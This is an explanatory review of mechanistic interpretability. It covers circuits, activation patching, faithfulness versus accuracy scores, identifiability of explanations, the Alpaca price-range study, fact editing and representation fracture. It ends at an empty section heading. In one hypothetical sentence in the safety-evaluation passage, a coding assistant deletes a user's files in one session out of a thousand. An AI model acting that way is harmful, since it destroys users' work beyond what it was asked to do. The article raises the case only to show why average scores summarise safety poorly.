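# Mechanistic interpretability and the evaluation of model quality

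## What do a causal analysis and a quality score each measure?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers break a network into components and try to recover the steps that lead from input to output. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compare this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. Model evaluation is the practice of running a network on test inputs and grading the results.

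Causal analyses and quality scores share prompts, datasets and some vocabulary, so their results are easy to confuse. An interpretability paper may report that a handful of components recovers 90% of performance. That means 90% of whatever the full model achieves, which may be poor. A benchmark accuracy of 90% means the model answered nine questions in ten correctly. Both figures can be true of the same network, but neither can be calculated from the other.

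### The parts of a language model

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two updates, one from its attention heads and one from a small feed-forward network (an MLP, or multi-layer perceptron), and adds both to the vector it received:

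vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention update + MLP update

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each entry in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. An activation is any intermediate number or vector that the network computes.

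An attention head is a unit that moves information between positions in the text. When the model processes the last word of a sentence, for example, a head assigns weights to the earlier words and copies information from the heavily weighted ones into the last word's vector. GPT-2 small, an often-studied 2019 OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, has 12 layers of 12 heads each.

A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for a concept. For the token "dog", a model may encode the features "animal" and "pet". A single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so many researchers train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the word more strictly, requiring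 that a feature predict the presence of its concept and have a causal effect on related behaviour.

A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. A well-known example uses two attention heads. Suppose the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", appears in a text, and "D" later appears again in "Mr D". An early head records at the position of "urs" that the previous token was "D". A later head, at the second "D", attends to that position and raises the logit of "urs".

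A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

### Observing and intervening

In probing, the researcher observes the model's activations without changing how it runs. To find out whether a component contributes to an output, the researcher has to change the component and run the model again. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "mechanistic" for work that examines a model's internals and uses such interventions to make causal claims. Rai and colleagues apply it to any description of a model's internals, so only their definition covers probing on its own.

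The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used interventions to trace how GPT-2 small performs this task, which they called indirect object identification. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads that works in three main steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

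Wang and colleagues measured the behaviour by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive value means that the model gives "Mary" the higher probability, and each extra unit multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 2.7. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on the task, or odds of about 35 to 1. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure to probability. A component that makes names in general more likely raises both logits, and the increases cancel in the difference. Contributions also add up in logits but not in probabilities, where an extra 2 on a logit may add 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the starting point. However, the measure counts damage to the model as an improvement if the damage only lowers the wrong name's logit.

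Ablation removes a component's contribution. The researcher runs the sentence, overwrites the output of one head, recomputes the later layers, and compares the new logit difference with the old one. Zero is the simplest replacement, but it is arbitrary, and later layers may depend on the head's usual output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, so they substituted the head's mean output over reference sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the repeated name. The mean can also be a value the head never produces, as when its activations lie around a circle and their mean is at the centre.

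Activation patching takes the replacement from another run of the model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. The clean run uses the original sentence, and the researcher stores its activations. The corrupted run uses a near-copy; for this task Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", so that the sentence ends "Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer becomes "John". The patched run uses the corrupted sentence again, with one head's activation restored from the clean run. Suppose that the logit difference, always Mary minus John, is +3 in the clean run, -3 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run. The normalised patching effect is then

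(patched - corrupted) / (clean - corrupted) = (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5

and restoring that one head has brought back half of the original behaviour.

The patch changes only what differs between the two sentences, so it isolates the computation that depends on which name repeats. Setting the head's output to zero would have removed everything the head carried, including information about grammar. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

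### A score for the model

A performance score needs no access to the internals. It has the form

Q(M) = average of score(M(x), y) over a stated distribution of inputs x and correct answers y

where M(x) is the model's output and "score" is a rule for grading one output against one answer. For accuracy, the rule gives 1 to a right answer and 0 to a wrong one.

A quality score depends on both the grading rule and the distribution of inputs, so GPT-2 small has no single accuracy on indirect object identification until both are fixed. Over 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, Wang and colleagues found that the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, yet gave the right name a mean probability of only 49%. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, their benchmark of interpretability methods, report 92% when the model generates the answer by always choosing its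 most likely token. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. These results differ partly because ranking the right name above one other name is easier than ranking it above the whole vocabulary, and the different sets of sentences may also contribute.

### A score for the explanation

Faithfulness measures how much of the model's own behaviour, right or wrong, a proposed circuit reproduces. Researchers keep the circuit's components running, ablate all the others, and measure the behaviour again. Mueller and colleagues use a normalised version from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024):

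F = (m(C) - m(empty)) / (m(M) - m(empty))

Here m is a behavioural measure averaged over a dataset, usually the logit difference. C is the circuit, M is the full model, and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. Subtracting m(empty) keeps that baseline from counting towards the circuit's score. A ratio of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the behaviour, and a ratio of 1 means it matches the full model's average. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the measured behaviour on a subject-verb agreement task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applies the same ratio to circuits built from individual neurons.

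F can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, even though it looks like a percentage. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another. Values above 1 can arise because some components reduce the model's preference for the right answer; Wang and colleagues found such heads in the name task. A circuit that omits them can prefer the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Omitting them then improves performance but makes the circuit a worse explanation of the full model, because the two no longer behave alike.

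The value also depends on how the researcher ablates. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that seemingly minor changes in the ablation method shift the scores considerably. Researchers who report F therefore need to state the measure, dataset and ablation method, much as they need to state the grading rule and distribution for Q.

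### Swapping the right and wrong answers

This invented example shows how the two scores differ. A model chooses between answers A and B on four questions. The table gives the logit difference (right answer minus wrong answer) for the full model, a proposed circuit and the empty model, which gives A a slightly higher logit on every question.

| Question | Right answer | Full model | Circuit | Empty model |
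|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | A | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | A | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | B | -1.0 | -1.0 | -0.4 |
| Mean | | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The full model answers three of the four questions correctly, so its accuracy is 0.75. The circuit's faithfulness is (1.8 - 0.2) / (2.2 - 0.2) = 1.6 / 2.0 = 0.8. The circuit reproduces the model's mistake on question 4 as well as its correct answers, which counts in the circuit's favour.

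Now suppose that the answer key had every label the wrong way round, and somebody corrects it. The model's weights and outputs stay as they were. Its accuracy drops from 0.75 to 0.25, and in general from q to 1 - q, provided there are no ties. Every logit difference changes sign, so the three means become -2.2, -1.8 and -0.2, and the faithfulness is

(-1.8 + 0.2) / (-2.2 + 0.2) = -1.6 / -2.0 = 0.8

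as before. The numerator and the denominator both change sign, and the ratio stays put. The same happens if m is the probability of the right answer and the two answers share all the probability between them. Each probability p becomes 1 - p, the ones cancel in the subtractions, and again both differences flip.

The quality score Q compares the model with the world, and the faithfulness score F compares an explanation with the model. Correcting the answer key changes the standard Q uses to judge the model, but it changes neither the model nor the explanation that F compares. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) similarly argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided correct answers, because researchers should be able to explain a model's wrong predictions just as well as its right ones. The logit difference does use the answer key,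 but for a fixed circuit and a choice between two answers, the key determines only the sign.

Researchers have found circuits that faithfully explain unwanted behaviour. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) examines text bias in language models that accept audio, using tasks in which the written and spoken inputs disagree. The study kept the smallest circuits with a normalised faithfulness above 0.8, which contained 20% of the components in a Qwen model and 10% in one called Ultravox. Those scores measure how well the circuits reproduce the models' behaviour on these tasks, not whether the models resolve the conflict correctly.

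The two scores are not fully independent. The swap leaves F unchanged only if the circuit stays the same, and a search that keeps only components that raise the right answer's logit would keep different ones after the swap. F is also unreliable when a model performs about the same as its fully ablated version, because the denominator is then close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value. Barez and colleagues note this problem for a closely related patching measure. It does not arise for a model that is reliably wrong, since its m(M) is large and negative.

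Mueller and colleagues nonetheless hold that a model should generally do a task well before a mechanistic analysis of that task is informative. GPT-2 small, which scored 0% on their addition questions, would therefore be a poor subject for studying addition. If most researchers choose tasks this way, published faithfulness scores will come mainly from models that do the task well, and may accompany high quality scores more often than the formulas require.

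### What the score belongs to, and which standard applies

Researchers in this area score models, explanations of models, and methods for finding explanations. Mueller and colleagues do all three in one paper, grading each model against correct answers, each circuit against the model it came from, and each method by the faithfulness of the circuits it finds across a range of sizes. A better method can give a more accurate account of a bad model without improving the model.

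Explanations can also be scored on qualities other than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. To illustrate the difference, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust the odd-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlights show nothing about how the model reached its answer. These explanations would score highly in a trial that measured only the users' success.

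"Quality" is just as loose a term when applied to the model itself. It may mean accuracy, which is measured against correct answers. It may mean realism, as with a network that generates photographs of faces. There is no single correct face, so evaluators ask human judges or compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones, as the widely used Fréchet inception distance (FID) does. Quality may also mean reliability under distribution shift, which requires a second distribution that differs from the first in a known way. Mueller and colleagues, for example, hold back a private test set of sentences with names and objects that appear in none of their public test or training data.

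Judging whether a model behaves safely requires a different kind of standard, one that states what the model must not do. An average score may summarise safety badly. A coding assistant that deletes a user's files in one session out of a thousand would score 99.9% for leaving them intact, but few people would call it safe.

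## What can a causal analysis establish, and what does it leave open?

Interpretability researchers use similar words for results that differ greatly in strength. One may write that a model "encodes" a concept after training a probe, and another may write the same after ablating a component and seeing the behaviour change. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Their running example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request.

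| Rung | Question | Typical method | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict refusal? | Probing | Whether the model uses this information |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Ablation, activation patching | Whether other mechanisms exist, and whether the effect holds on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, which the model answered, what change would have made it refuse? | A test on the individual case | Whether the answer holds for other prompts |

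If h stands for the activations at one layer, an association between h and refusal means that p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal). An intervention instead estimates p(refusal | do(h := h')), the probability of refusal when the researcher sets the activations to h' and lets the rest of the network run. Activations can be associated with refusal without causing it. Suppose that an early layer encodes the mention of a weapon, and that this causes both refusal and a pattern in a later layer. A probe on the later layer will predict refusals well, even if changing that layer has no effect on them.

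Counterfactual questions are easier to answer about networks than about patients in one respect, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. The difficulty is deciding what else to hold fixed. Later layers react to the change, and the answer may depend on whether the researcher allows this or keeps their activations at their original values.

### An audit of published claims

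Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how often the wording of a claim goes beyond the evidence. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers, which had appeared between 2021 and 2026 at machine-learning and language-processing venues or as preprints. They chose the papers to cover the main methods but did not draw a formally stratified sample. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, extracted the claims under human oversight and gave each one two rungs, one for the method and one for the wording. The score was

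gap = max(0, rung of the wording - rung of the method)

A paper gets a gap of 1 if it uses activation patching and refers to "the circuit", because the codebook counts that phrase as third-rung language. It gets a gap of 2 if it uses a trained probe and the word "encodes".

Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) had a gap above zero, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%. The average rate was 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied work.

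Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, then rated the same claims using a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. They had set 0.6 in advance as the threshold for substantial agreement. Alpha was 0.66 for the method, above the threshold, and 0.56 for the wording, below it. DeepSeek V3 found a gap in 34% of claims and Mistral Large in 66%. Opus 4.5 found one in 42%, about 12 points lower than in its first round. Human checking was limited to judging about 25 claims used for calibration and fact-checking 43 against the original papers.

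The coding rules also raise the rate. A hedge such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's rung. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified the 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional phrasing, the rate fell to 47%. The codebook puts "X encodes Y" on the third rung, but their checklist for practitioners treats it as a claim of association. If the codebook did the same, many of the gaps for probing papers would disappear.

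Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy, because they compared each paper's wording with its method and did not test the findings. The audit is good evidence that readers can easily conclude more from these papers than the experiments support, but it gives only a rough idea of how often this happens.

### Why a large effect does not single out a mechanism

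The shift from "a circuit" to "the circuit" matters because a network can have several. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which an input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. Four circuits are possible, and each is run with the nodes outside it ablated to 0. Forcing a value on a node outside a circuit has no effect on that circuit's output.

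| | X = 1 | X = 0 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, three of the four circuits match the model exactly, so all three would get a perfect faithfulness score. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and since the two nodes are interchangeable, no rule that treats them equally can break the tie. Ablating either node alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests one node at a time might conclude that neither matters. Only the forced values in the last two columns show that the model uses both.

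Language models contain redundancy of this kind. In the name task from the previous section, backup heads partly replace the name movers when a researcher ablates them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation during factual recall, where knocking out one attention layer increased the effect of another. Suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit, and other layers contribute 1.5 more than usual in its absence. Ablating the layer lowers the logit by only 0.5, a quarter of the layer's contribution in the intact model. A ranking of components by ablation effect would place this layer too low.

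*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews several explanations of this apparent self-repair. One is that the late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's score, lower it less when an ablation has already weakened that token. Another is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream. Removing one contribution may shorten the vector, and the rescaling then enlarges the contributions that remain. Neither process requires a dedicated backup component, which may help explain a puzzle raised by McGrath and colleagues. A model never undergoes ablation in normal use, so the capacity to withstand it seems a waste of parameters. They also asked whether the component responsible for the output is the one that has the effect in the intact network or those that compensate after its removal, a question that an ablation experiment alone does not settle.

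Rival explanations are hard to count in a large model, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. When they instead started with candidate algorithms and looked for each in the network, more than one fitted, and a single algorithm could fit different parts of the activations. The networks were tiny, so the counts do not carry over to language models. But the result shows that passing the field's usual tests does not guarantee that an explanation is unique.

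### Questions with one answer and questions with several

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence could in principle determine it uniquely. *Dead Salmons* applies the idea to explanations by scoring each candidate explanation e on a chosen set of questions about the network:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

D measures the error of a single answer. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest L, ignoring differences the researcher has declared unimportant. In the two-node example, three candidates tie at zero when the questions cover only ordinary inputs. Adding questions about forced values leaves only one. The network is the same in both cases, so the ambiguity came from the choice of questions. Adding questions cannot enlarge the set of perfect explanations.

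A benchmark score estimates how often a model answers correctly on a stated distribution under a stated grading rule. That rate has one true value, which a larger test set estimates more precisely. *Dead Salmons* calls this inference problem well-posed, while noting that its usefulness depends on the quality of the benchmark. Estimating the average effect of a specified ablation on a specified measure is equally well-posed. But a large effect does not establish that the mechanism is located in the ablated component, because several locations may fit the same evidence, and more data of the same kind will not show which one is correct.

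All of this is compatible with believing that a network implements one particular algorithm. In the example, the true account is that both nodes copy the input, and the forced values reveal this. The objection is to claiming that a network implements an algorithm before the evidence has ruled out the alternatives. In a large model, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidate algorithms, particularly if a backup route is active only in some contexts.

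A separate problem is that an analysis can return an explanation when there is nothing to explain. The paper's title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparent brain responses from an analysis that did not correct for the number of tests. The equivalent control for a neural network is to repeat the analysis on copies with random weights. *Dead Salmons* does this for probes that read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, with 100 randomised copies and the test

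p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (number of random copies + 1)

Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the token vectors and survives a pass through random layers. If we compare a probe only with guessing, we therefore credit the network with information that was in its input.

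### Looking for an algorithm in Alpaca

Researchers can rule out some explanations of a model's behavior by writing down an algorithm and testing its predictions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, did this with Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. They told it to answer "yes" if an amount of money lay within a given price range and "no" otherwise, and it was right 85% of the time.

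One of their hypotheses was that Alpaca makes two checks, whether the amount is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and outputs yes if both pass. They tested it with interchange interventions, which replace a single variable's value in one run with its value from another. For example, a base prompt might have the range $2.00 to $6.00 and the amount $1.00, which fails the lower check but passes the upper one, so the answer is no. A source prompt might have the range $3.00 to $7.00 and the amount $5.00, which passes both. Copying the result of the lower check from the source into the base changes the algorithm's answer to yes, because both checks now pass. The researcher then copies only the part of the network's activations that supposedly holds the result of the lower check, and sees whether the network's answer also changes to yes. Interchange intervention accuracy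 (IIA) is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

The researcher also has to find the part of the activations to swap. Each activation vector in Alpaca has 4,096 numbers, and the result of a check may be spread over many of them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of the vector, which gives it a new set of axes, and swaps the values along some of those axes. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation so that the network's outputs after the swap move closer to the algorithm's. In the original method, the researcher had to guess how many axes the variable takes up. Wu and colleagues' version, Boundless DAS, also learns this number. It starts with soft boundaries that blend the base and source values, and sharpens them during training until each value comes entirely from one run.

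The study compared four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly, so input-output behaviour alone could not distinguish them. The highest IIA at any layer and token position was 0.90 for the lower check on its own and 0.86 for the two checks together, compared with about 0.50 for random rotations in both cases. An algorithm that measures the distance from the midpoint of the range reached 0.70, and one that treats the range as a single unit reached 0.72, compared with about 0.60 for random rotations. The result for the lower check also held for a price range that was not used in the search. The result for the two checks together held for prompts with irrelevant text in front and for instructions that asked for "True" and "False".

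Wu and colleagues then tested the two-check algorithm on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong. The IIA still reached 0.71, and the pattern of scores across layers and positions had a correlation of 0.84 with the original pattern. Alpaca may therefore perform the same checks on these prompts and go wrong at a later step. Task accuracy also depends on how researchers generate the output and how strictly they grade it, so it can be low even when the intermediate steps are correct. An algorithm that predicted a model's errors could in principle reach an IIA of 1 even if the model's accuracy was poor.

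The score of 0.71 calls for some caution because a flexible search can find patterns that arose by chance. Boundless DAS reached an IIA of 0.69 on a network of the same design with random weights, where always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.66. But those alignments fell to zero in every robustness test, while the ones in Alpaca transferred. The transfer results and the correlation of 0.84 are better evidence than the raw score that the checks are real.

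A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one. Boundless DAS looks for variables along straight axes and could miss one that the model represents in a highly non-linear way. Gradient descent can also settle on a poor solution, so Wu and colleagues ran each search three times and reported the best result. They could also test only the algorithms they had thought of. They note that even a perfect score would not make an algorithm the only correct description, and *Dead Salmons* cites later work in which incompatible algorithms both scored highly on the same network.

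### Finding a fact and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that the place to edit a fact in a model is where causal analysis locates it. The paper examined causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, so that the model loses the fact, and then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers. In one example, noise on "Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The tracing effect is the fraction of the lost probability that the restoration brings back.

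Hase and colleagues made their edits mainly with ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one MLP layer so that the model completes a prompt with a chosen false answer. ROME's developers had picked an early-to-middle layer because tracing effects, averaged over many facts, were largest there. Hase and colleagues instead looked at individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly, edited each at several layers, and compared the edit's success with the tracing effect at the same layer.

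The assumption implies that edits should work best where tracing effects are large. The correlation between edit success and tracing effect was -0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Edits also worked where tracing suggested that the model did not store the fact.

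ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But the result was similar with other editing methods and with goals such as erasing or strengthening a fact. There, the choice of layer explained less of the variation in success (58.5% on average across all the combinations), and tracing added at most 3.2 points. Tracing results were most closely related to editing success in an artificial task made to resemble causal tracing, in which the edit had to restore the right answer on a noisy input. Even there, always editing the same good layer worked better than following the tracing results.

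Hase and colleagues explain this by how information builds up in the residual stream. Many layers could supply a given fact, and an edit at one can override what others have added. Causal tracing measures which activations carry the fact when the model runs normally, but an editor needs to know which weights would change the output most effectively. The findings show that a successful edit is poor evidence that the researcher found where the model kept the fact. They come from two models and short English prompts, so they do not rule out that localisation could sometimes help an editor.

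The later paper *Dead Salmons* notes that the experiment determines the tracing effect but not whether the fact is located at that point. Joshi and colleagues cite studies in which edits reverted when someone paraphrased the prompt, or failed to combine with other edits. They propose asking before an edit which prompts it should carry over to, and on what assumptions, so that a failure would count against a stated prediction.

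### Dependence and use

A well-run intervention supports the claim that replacing a component's output in a specific way, on specific inputs, changes a measure by a specific amount. In the name task, for sentences from the tested templates and a stated replacement for each head's output, a researcher can say that GPT-2 small's preference for the right name depends on certain heads. If corrupting a component in a clean run has only a small effect, a backup component may have taken over. Researchers can look for one by ablating the main components first and then measuring how much more damage a further ablation does. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes this technique in its review of earlier work.

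Interchange interventions support a more specific claim, that the model uses a hypothesised route. An ablation can cause damage for many reasons, because the rest of the network receives an input that it may never otherwise receive. A swap is much less likely to turn "no" into "yes" by accident exactly when the algorithm predicts it, provided that the swap also works on prompts not used in the search. Wu and colleagues found this kind of evidence that Alpaca uses boundary checks on the price task. The evidence extends to prompts that Alpaca got wrong, so a researcher could not tell how often its answers were right just from knowing that it makes these checks.

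## Can two models score the same and work differently inside?

Two models with the same score can give different answers. If each gets 90 of 100 questions right, they can disagree on as many as 20. Two models may also agree on every test question but differ on other inputs. Even networks that give the same output for every possible input can have different activations. Linear networks are the simplest case, because a little algebra turns one network into another that computes the same function with different activations.

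### One function, many hidden layers

A two-layer linear network multiplies an input vector by a matrix W1 to get its hidden activations, then multiplies these by W2 to get the output. For any invertible matrix A,

W2 W1 = (W2 A^-1)(A W1)

so a network with the weights A W1 and W2 A^-1 computes the same function, but its hidden activations are A times the original ones.

Suppose the task is to copy two numbers and the original network uses the identity matrix in both layers. Let A have rows (1, 3) and (0, 1), so its inverse has rows (1, -3) and (0, 1).

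| | Original network | Transformed network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations for input (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Hidden activations for input (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Cosine similarity of these two vectors | 0 | 0.95 |
| Output for input (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| The same output after adding 0.1 to every second-layer weight | (0.1, 1.1) | (0.4, 1.4) |
| Sum of all squared weights | 4 | 22 |

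Cosine similarity is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 for those that point the same way. Both networks copy perfectly, but someone who looked only at their hidden layers would think the two inputs were unrelated in the original network and nearly identical in the transformed one.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every set of weights that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible training error. They identified four families of solutions. In two of them, the general and the least-squares solutions, the hidden layer can take almost any form. The other two have either the smallest possible weights or the smallest possible hidden activations. In these two, the hidden layer can only be rotated or reflected, which preserves lengths and angles. A single neuron's activity can therefore still look arbitrary, but the similarities between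 the hidden vectors for different inputs are fixed.

Braun and colleagues call these last two families task-specific, but one can reflect the task more clearly than the other. In an example with items arranged in a tree, the solution with the smallest activations grouped the items as the tree does. The solution with the smallest weights did so only weakly, because the arbitrary coding of the inputs also affected it.

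Neither good accuracy on new data nor robustness to input noise forces a network into a task-specific solution. The two networks in the table compute the same function, so noise in the input would disturb their outputs equally. Noise in the weights affects them differently, as the row with the added 0.1 shows. Braun and colleagues found that networks robust to weight noise must use task-specific representations. Their proofs cover two-layer linear networks, and they rely on simulations for nonlinear ones.

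Among least-squares solutions, a standard test of whether two hidden layers have similar geometry randomly gave significant or insignificant results. A researcher who does not know which kind of solution a network has found therefore cannot use such a test to tell whether two networks compute the same thing.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that had matching outputs but were trained very differently. One set came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures, including one of a skull. A small network drew each picture by computing every pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. Users picked the pictures they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew them to produce the next generation.

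Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in standard layers without changing its computation. They then trained the same architecture from random weights by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, until it drew practically the same skull.

The network's only input is a position in the picture, so plotting a neuron's activation at every pixel produces an image of everything the neuron does. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and some neurons correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. The gradient-trained network contains irregular patterns, with no symmetry until the output layer. Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the gradient-trained network,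 changing a weight produced distortions with no recognisable meaning. The difference remained when they changed the weights in random directions.

Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organisation a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. A fractured entangled representation encodes one concept in several disconnected pieces, and unrelated concepts interfere with each other. They infer that fracture could harm generalisation, because a network may apply a principle in some contexts but not others. It could also harm learning. If a model has separate arithmetic mechanisms for calculus and physics, improving one will not improve the other.

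The skull experiment does not test these inferences. The picture covers every input in the task, so there was no unseen data on which the gradient-trained network could fail. The selection method also favoured the evolved network in the weight test. Picbreeder's users chose among mutated pictures, so networks whose mutations gave appealing results left more descendants, while gradient descent rewarded only a match to the target.

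For large models, Kumar and colleagues offer fracture as a hypothesis and support it mainly with inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, which could mean that its representation is unified or only that its training covered more cases. GPT-3's mistake also doesn't establish that it had two addition mechanisms, since a single mechanism may have received the wrong numbers from an earlier step.

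### Tests of the fracture hypothesis

Lehman and Stanley, who helped write the skull paper, have since tested the claim about learning in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026). They trained networks on only part of their inputs, first towards a variation of the original pattern and then back again. After many cycles, they measured the damage to the part that received no training.

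Their simplest task is the function y = |x|. A unified network can compute it as

y = k (max(x, 0) + max(-x, 0))

with k = 1. Training on positive inputs towards a slope of 1.1 moves k to 1.1, which changes both sides together, and training back to a slope of 1 restores both. Lehman and Stanley found that unified networks forgot substantially less than networks trained from scratch, both on this function and on pictures. Training new networks to imitate unified representations also reduced forgetting, which is evidence that the representation itself makes the difference.

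The advantage depends on the new data. Asymmetric examples can break the shared structure, and so can a compatible change that is too large for one step. The experiment also seems to say more about entanglement than about fracture. Consider a network with a separate slope for each side:

y = k1 max(x, 0) + k2 max(-x, 0)

It is fractured because it represents the symmetry twice, but training on positive inputs never changes k2, so the negative side would remain intact through any number of cycles. Duplication alone therefore does not cause forgetting, although it does prevent an improvement on one side from carrying over to the other.

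Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to make gradient descent produce more regular representations. They trained a second network to compress the main network's activations, and rewarded the main network for making them easy to compress. On division modulo 97, a transformer trained without the second network fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to reach 99% accuracy on held-out ones. With the second network, the median run reached that accuracy in about a twelfth as many steps. Both versions eventually reach the same accuracy, so the benefit is faster learning, though the step count excludes the work of training the second network.

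Other experiments suggest that fracture is a matter of degree. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions for Picbreeder images, but only at certain network depths and with certain connection patterns. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder with AI models that process images and text making the selections. Changing the weights of the resulting network that draws a skull altered the picture fairly smoothly, but no weight neatly controlled a feature such as the mouth.

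The evidence from language models is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite studies in which models do arithmetic with collections of rules that each apply only within a certain range. But *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B reuses one base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. One model may well have unified mechanisms for some skills and fractured ones for others. Nobody has yet measured how common either kind is in a large model, or how much fractured mechanisms reduce performance.

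### The clock and the pizza

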